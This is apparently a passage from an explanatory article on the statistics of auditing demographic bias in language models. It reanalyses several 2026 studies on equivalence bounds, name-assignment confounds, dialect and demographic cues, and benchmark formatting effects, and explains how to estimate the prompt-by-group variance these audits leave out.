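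Subtraction removes the original intercepts, such as the effect of a disaster that makes every act seem more acceptable. A random intercept in the model of the differences lets the gap itself be larger for some disasters or wordings, and corresponds to a random slope in a model of the original ratings. An auditor who analyses differences must therefore still include an effect for the prompt if each prompt contributes several differences.

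All six models rated violence against men as more acceptable, and the average gap was positive for every combination of model, act and disaster. However, granite-switch's interval for abuse runs from −0.13 to 1.21, which includes zero. Five disasters and ten wordings are also a small sample for estimating the average gap across other disasters and wordings, and Havinga warns that intervals based on so few units tend to be too narrow.

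The gap also depended heavily on whether the act would prevent a disaster. For harassment, pplx-decider's gap was 2.76 points on the seven-point scale when the act would prevent a nuclear apocalypse. When there was no disaster to prevent, no model's gap for harassment, abuse or torture exceeded 0.22. One likely reason is that the models rate pointless violence near the bottom of the scale whoever the victim is, which leaves little room for a gap.

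### Twelve applications and no significant gap

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of a question can reverse a gap between groups. Martin Lukk's FairFund-Bench, a benchmark on charitable aid, had found that language models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

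Each domain has 12 applications, which are the prompts that differ in task. The 40 pairs of names include five for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes/no decision, or ranked four applications. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian against white, and women against men). None was significant after correction for multiple tests.

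Applicants with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. Taken alone, the lending result has a p-value of about 0.002, but with 36 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0014 to pass by itself. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a small, consistent advantage in ratings would fit their data.

### What the equivalence bounds establish

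In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the gap is at least as large as a chosen margin and checks whether the data contradict this. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings from the aid benchmark.

The test has two parts, one for a gap in each direction, each at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking whether a 90% interval lies inside the margin. For hiring ratings, the interval runs from about 0.010 to 0.084. The bound is the end further from zero, 0.084, so the data rule out an average gap of 0.090 for these applications.

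| Black and white applicants in hiring | Estimated gap | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.047 points | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Rankings, original 150 sets of four | 0.03 positions | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| Rankings, after adding 600 sets | 0.008 positions | 0.067 | 0.052 |

From the original rankings, the researchers could not rule out a gap as large as the published one. They then collected 600 more sets, and the bound fell inside the margin. They disclose that they decided to collect more after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a gap of 0.067 in either area.

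Vohra and Ravikiran also planted gaps in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. For a planted gap of 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, with an interval that included zero. The analysis works for large gaps, but this check provides little evidence about gaps near the margin.

The margin also limits the conclusion, because it is the size of an earlier finding and nobody has shown that a smaller gap would be harmless. The hiring ratings pass the equivalence test even though their interval excludes zero, so there is probably a small gap, below the published size.

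### Generalising from 12 applications

The main analysis has random intercepts for the application, the pair of names and the set of four. The name intercept matters because each name belongs to only one racial group, just as each university belonged to one tier in the audit that Gallo and colleagues reanalysed. Here names made very little difference, and the standard deviation of their intercepts was 0.004 times that of the scores.

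The main analysis has no random slope for the application, so if the gap varies between applications, the bounds are too narrow to generalize beyond the ones tested. With 12 applications, a standard deviation of only about 0.045 rating points in the gap would move the hiring bound to its margin. The researchers refitted their model with random slopes and report that the estimates changed by at most 0.004. But in a balanced audit, adding slopes should hardly change the estimates. It changes the standard errors, which they do not report for this refit.

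They also left out each application in turn, and no main result moved by more than 0.02. This shows that no single application produced the whole result, but it is a weak test of whether the gap is the same across applications. Removing one of 12 applications changes the average by only one-eleventh of that application's distance from it. One application's gap could therefore lie 0.22 from the average, several times the average gap itself, and removing it would still move the average by only 0.02.

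The 600 additional ranking sets have the same weakness. They narrowed the interval from ±0.11 to ±0.05, as expected, but they only rearranged the same 12 applications. Another 12 applications would have been more informative about hiring in general.

Vohra and Ravikiran list another limitation, the lack of an estimate of variation between runs. This limitation is less serious for the average gap because the interval already allows for chance variation in single responses.

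### How −0.32 became −0.01

Vohra and Ravikiran also repeated part of the hiring test with two paraphrases of the instruction. With the first paraphrase, applicants with Black names appeared to do 0.32 standard deviations worse (95% interval −0.42 to −0.22). They had shown a slight advantage with the original instruction, so the new wording seemed to have reversed the gap.

The cause was the schedule that assigned names to applications. To save requests, the researchers used only some of the 480 combinations, and the schedule moved through the names in regular steps. The pattern of steps shared a common factor with the number of applications, so each application was paired with only certain names, and Black names were paired more often with the weaker applications.

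The primary test shows how strong those applications were, because it paired every application with every name. The third column of numbers in the table below is the difference that the applications alone would have produced.

| Instruction | Average rating, Black names | Average rating, white names | Difference due to the applications | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
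| First paraphrase | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.43 | +0.01 |
| Second paraphrase | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| First paraphrase, names reassigned | 3.23 | 3.17 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Second paraphrase, names reassigned | 3.27 | 3.24 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

The raw difference for the first paraphrase is 3.01 − 3.43 = −0.42 points, or −0.32 standard deviations of the ratings (SD = 1.33). The applications account for all of this difference. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, they estimated that the paraphrase changed the gap by −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06. They then reran the test with every racial group equally represented on every application, and the change was +0.01.

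The audit had unintentionally become partly nested, so the differences between applications only partly cancelled out. Sending more requests on the same schedule would have made the false result look even more certain.

The second paraphrase had the same imbalance, but its fitted gap was +0.01 from the start. This may be because a model that estimates each application's level can correct for unequal numbers as long as both groups appear on the same applications. An auditor can catch the problem without fitting a model by checking that each group's applications have the same average baseline score.

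### Shifts in the average and shifts in the gap

A change of prompt can shift both groups' scores equally, or it can change the gap between them. Suppose a new wording lowers women's and men's scores by 0.50 points each in the 20-prompt audit. The average falls from 6.00 to 5.50, but the gap stays at 0.08, so pairing removes the effect of the wording. If the wording instead lowers women's scores by 0.60 and men's by 0.40, the average still falls by 0.50, but the gap becomes −0.12. Pairing cannot remove this effect, because the gap is what the auditor wants to measure.

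Position in a list is an example of the first kind. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, more than any demographic group gained or lost. The researchers rotated the order so that every racial group came first equally often, which kept this advantage from affecting the measured gap between groups.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, from January 2026, includes both kinds. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 14.8 million versions of their medical, salary and legal questions, and tested signals of gender as well as race.

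The type of signal changed the average answers a great deal. GPT-5.2 recommended medical care in 72% of cases under one condition and 92% under another. Chance could not explain such differences, since the spread between conditions was 5 to 18 times the largest standard deviation across five repeated runs. But much of the shift was common to both racial groups. When each signal's effect was measured prompt by prompt, the shifts for Black and white users under the same signal had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.66 for one racial group under two different types of signal.

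The gap between groups also changed with the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice studied, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. An auditor who relied on a single signal would have reached a conclusion that differed from the majority direction for that combination in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

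These figures show that the direction is unstable, but many of the gaps were small. Llama's recommended salaries for Black users were between 99.4% and 101.5% of those for white users, depending on the signal. A reversal within that range matters little in practice. The majority direction is also an unreliable standard, because in two of the nine combinations five of the eight signals disagreed with it.

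Dialect disagreed with the majority most often, in six of the nine combinations for race. Unlike the others, it compares requests in African American Vernacular English with the same requests in standard English with no signal of race. If the models respond to the grammar, that response affects only one side of the comparison and becomes part of the gap.

The huge number of prompts provides less certainty than it seems to, because they all come from 185 descriptions of symptoms, 100 job profiles and 197 legal situations, combined with different questions, cities and signals. The researchers' regressions remove differences between prompts but hold the effect of race constant across them. For Llama's legal advice, the effect of the signalled race was −0.0153 with a standard error of 0.0002. The standard error is this small because the regression treated about five million responses as independent.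 If the effect varied across the 197 situations with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error for legal situations in general would be at least 0.007, and the effect would be only about twice its standard error.

### Twenty-two ways to format a fairness test

In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (May 2026), Tang, Truong and colleagues varied only the formatting of benchmark questions. They presented the answer choices in 11 ways, such as with letters, numbers or bullets, and had the model give either its answer or its reasons first, for a total of 22 formats. They tested 13 models and ran every format five times.

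One benchmark, BBQ, has questions about two people that invite a stereotype, such as whether the man or the woman was the secretary. Only some of the questions include enough information to answer them. The second benchmark, Difference-Awareness, tests whether a model can identify when demographic groups should be treated differently.

Tang and colleagues report eta squared, the share of variance in scores that lay between formats. It tends to be too high, for the same reason as the variance of prompt averages. With 22 formats and five runs of each, chance alone would give an average of 21/109, or 0.19. The table below converts the median shares to the ICC for a single run.

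| Score | Median share between formats | Corresponding ICC |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, questions that can be answered | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| BBQ, questions that cannot be answered | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Difference-Awareness, recognising relevant differences | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Difference-Awareness, using the context | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Formatting still accounts for much of the variance after this conversion, although its share is typically slightly less than half for the first BBQ score. A "prompt" here is a way of formatting the same questions, so these ICCs are not comparable with one calculated across different tasks. The highest values are also for the Difference-Awareness scores, which are the least like a gap because they measure how well a model recognises when groups should be treated differently.

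BBQ scores already measure the direction of bias. Zero means no preference for the stereotyped answer, so an auditor has no second group's score to subtract to remove the effect of formatting. On questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash's score furthest from zero was 0.122 and its nearest was −0.002. Tang and colleagues describe the ratio, about 57 to 1, as a change in both size and direction. The ratio is large mainly because −0.002 is almost zero, and most of their other examples of reversed signs also involve a score near zero. Their tables list only the nearest and furthest scores, so larger reversals could exist in between. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two listed BBQ scores never had opposite signs.

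Part of the movement may still come from a change in average behaviour. On questions that lack the necessary information, the BBQ score is how often a model names a person multiplied by how strongly those choices favour the stereotype. In Havinga's tests, pplx-decider named someone in 8% of the gender questions, and 81% of those answers fitted the stereotype, so its score was 0.08 × (2 × 0.81 − 1) = 0.05. If a new format led it to guess more often, naming someone 20% of the time, the score would rise to 0.12 even if the share of those answers that fitted the stereotype stayed at 81%.

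The choice of questions also affects the scores. On answerable questions, a model that makes no mistakes scores zero only if the stereotyped answer is correct for exactly half of them. With 100 questions drawn at random, such a model's score would have a standard deviation of 0.10. The gender scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 for GPT-5.5, from 0.12 to 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.10 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 70B. These models may share a bias, but an uneven sample of questions could produce the same pattern. Comparing formats cannot distinguish the two explanations because every format uses the same questions.

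Tang and colleagues propose replacing such tests with conversations between two copies of a model, one of which has a demographic identity. They measure how often each copy gives way in a disagreement and compare identities under identical conditions. They use one format for all eight million conversations and point out that its effect on the general rate of giving way cancels in the comparison. This is correct, but if the format also makes the model treat two identities more differently, that effect would not cancel. To rule that out, they would have to repeat the comparison in other formats.

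### The variance that these audits leave out

The five audits differ in whether their intervals allow the gap to vary between prompts, and in what readers can learn about that variation.

| Audit | Where the gap could vary | Does the main analysis allow for it? | Published evidence of how much it varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 70 decisions | Yes | A plot of individual decisions |
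| Havinga | 70 decisions | Yes | Intervals that imply an upper limit |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 12 applications per domain | No | The largest change when one application is left out |
| The demographic-cue study | 482 situations and several signals | Across signals, by reporting each separately | The range across signals |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 formats and the benchmark questions | Across formats only | The share of variance between formats |

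None of the entries in the last column is the prompt-by-group variance, and other audits publish statistics that are easy to mistake for it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) fits mixed models with a random intercept for each text and reports ICCs of 0.57 and 0.58. The table rounds the two variances behind each ICC to 0.00, so either could be as large as almost 0.005. That would be a standard deviation of 0.07, seven times some of the effects that the same table marks as highly significant. The ICCs give only the ratio of these unknown variances, and because the table lists no random slope, it doesn't show how the gap varies.

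*RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for users in India, comes closer. It reports both the size of the gaps between demographic groups and how consistently each model ranks those groups across prompt settings. Claude Opus 4.7 had moderate gaps but the most consistent rankings. Reporting both is useful because a moderate gap that always favours the same people has different consequences from one that changes direction. But consistency depends on the average gap, the variation in the gap and the noise between runs, so a model could rank groups inconsistently because it treats them almost equally.

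Analysts could often add the missing variance without collecting new responses. Havinga has published the answers of all five open models. For each model, an analyst could calculate the variance of the 70 gaps, then subtract 1/45 of the variance of the differences within a decision. The square root of the result is the standard deviation of the gap across decisions, in the same log-odds units as the average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, 70 decisions are enough for a 95% interval from about 14% below the estimate to 20% above it.

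Vohra and Ravikiran have also released their raw responses. An analyst could subtract the average for white names from the average for Black names on each application, then use the 12 resulting gaps to calculate a standard error that generalizes to other applications. Each application has ten pairs of Black names and ten of white names, and the analyst could use the variation among them, in place of repeated runs, to separate real differences in the gap from noise. With only 12 applications, however, the interval for the standard deviation would extend from 29% below the estimate to 70% above it, so a precise estimate would require more applications.

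For the demographic-cue study, the analyst would calculate one gap for each situation under each signal and report the standard deviation separately for names, dialect and the other signals, because a pooled figure would mix different kinds of treatment. For a formatting study like that of Tang and colleagues, the analyst would need the answers to individual questions to include effects for both question and format in the statistical model. The analyst should also analyse separately how often the language model names anyone and whom it names.

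An audit that collected only one response, using one name, for each combination of prompt and demographic group needs new data to estimate the noise to subtract. Repeating a random subset of its prompts would provide that estimate.
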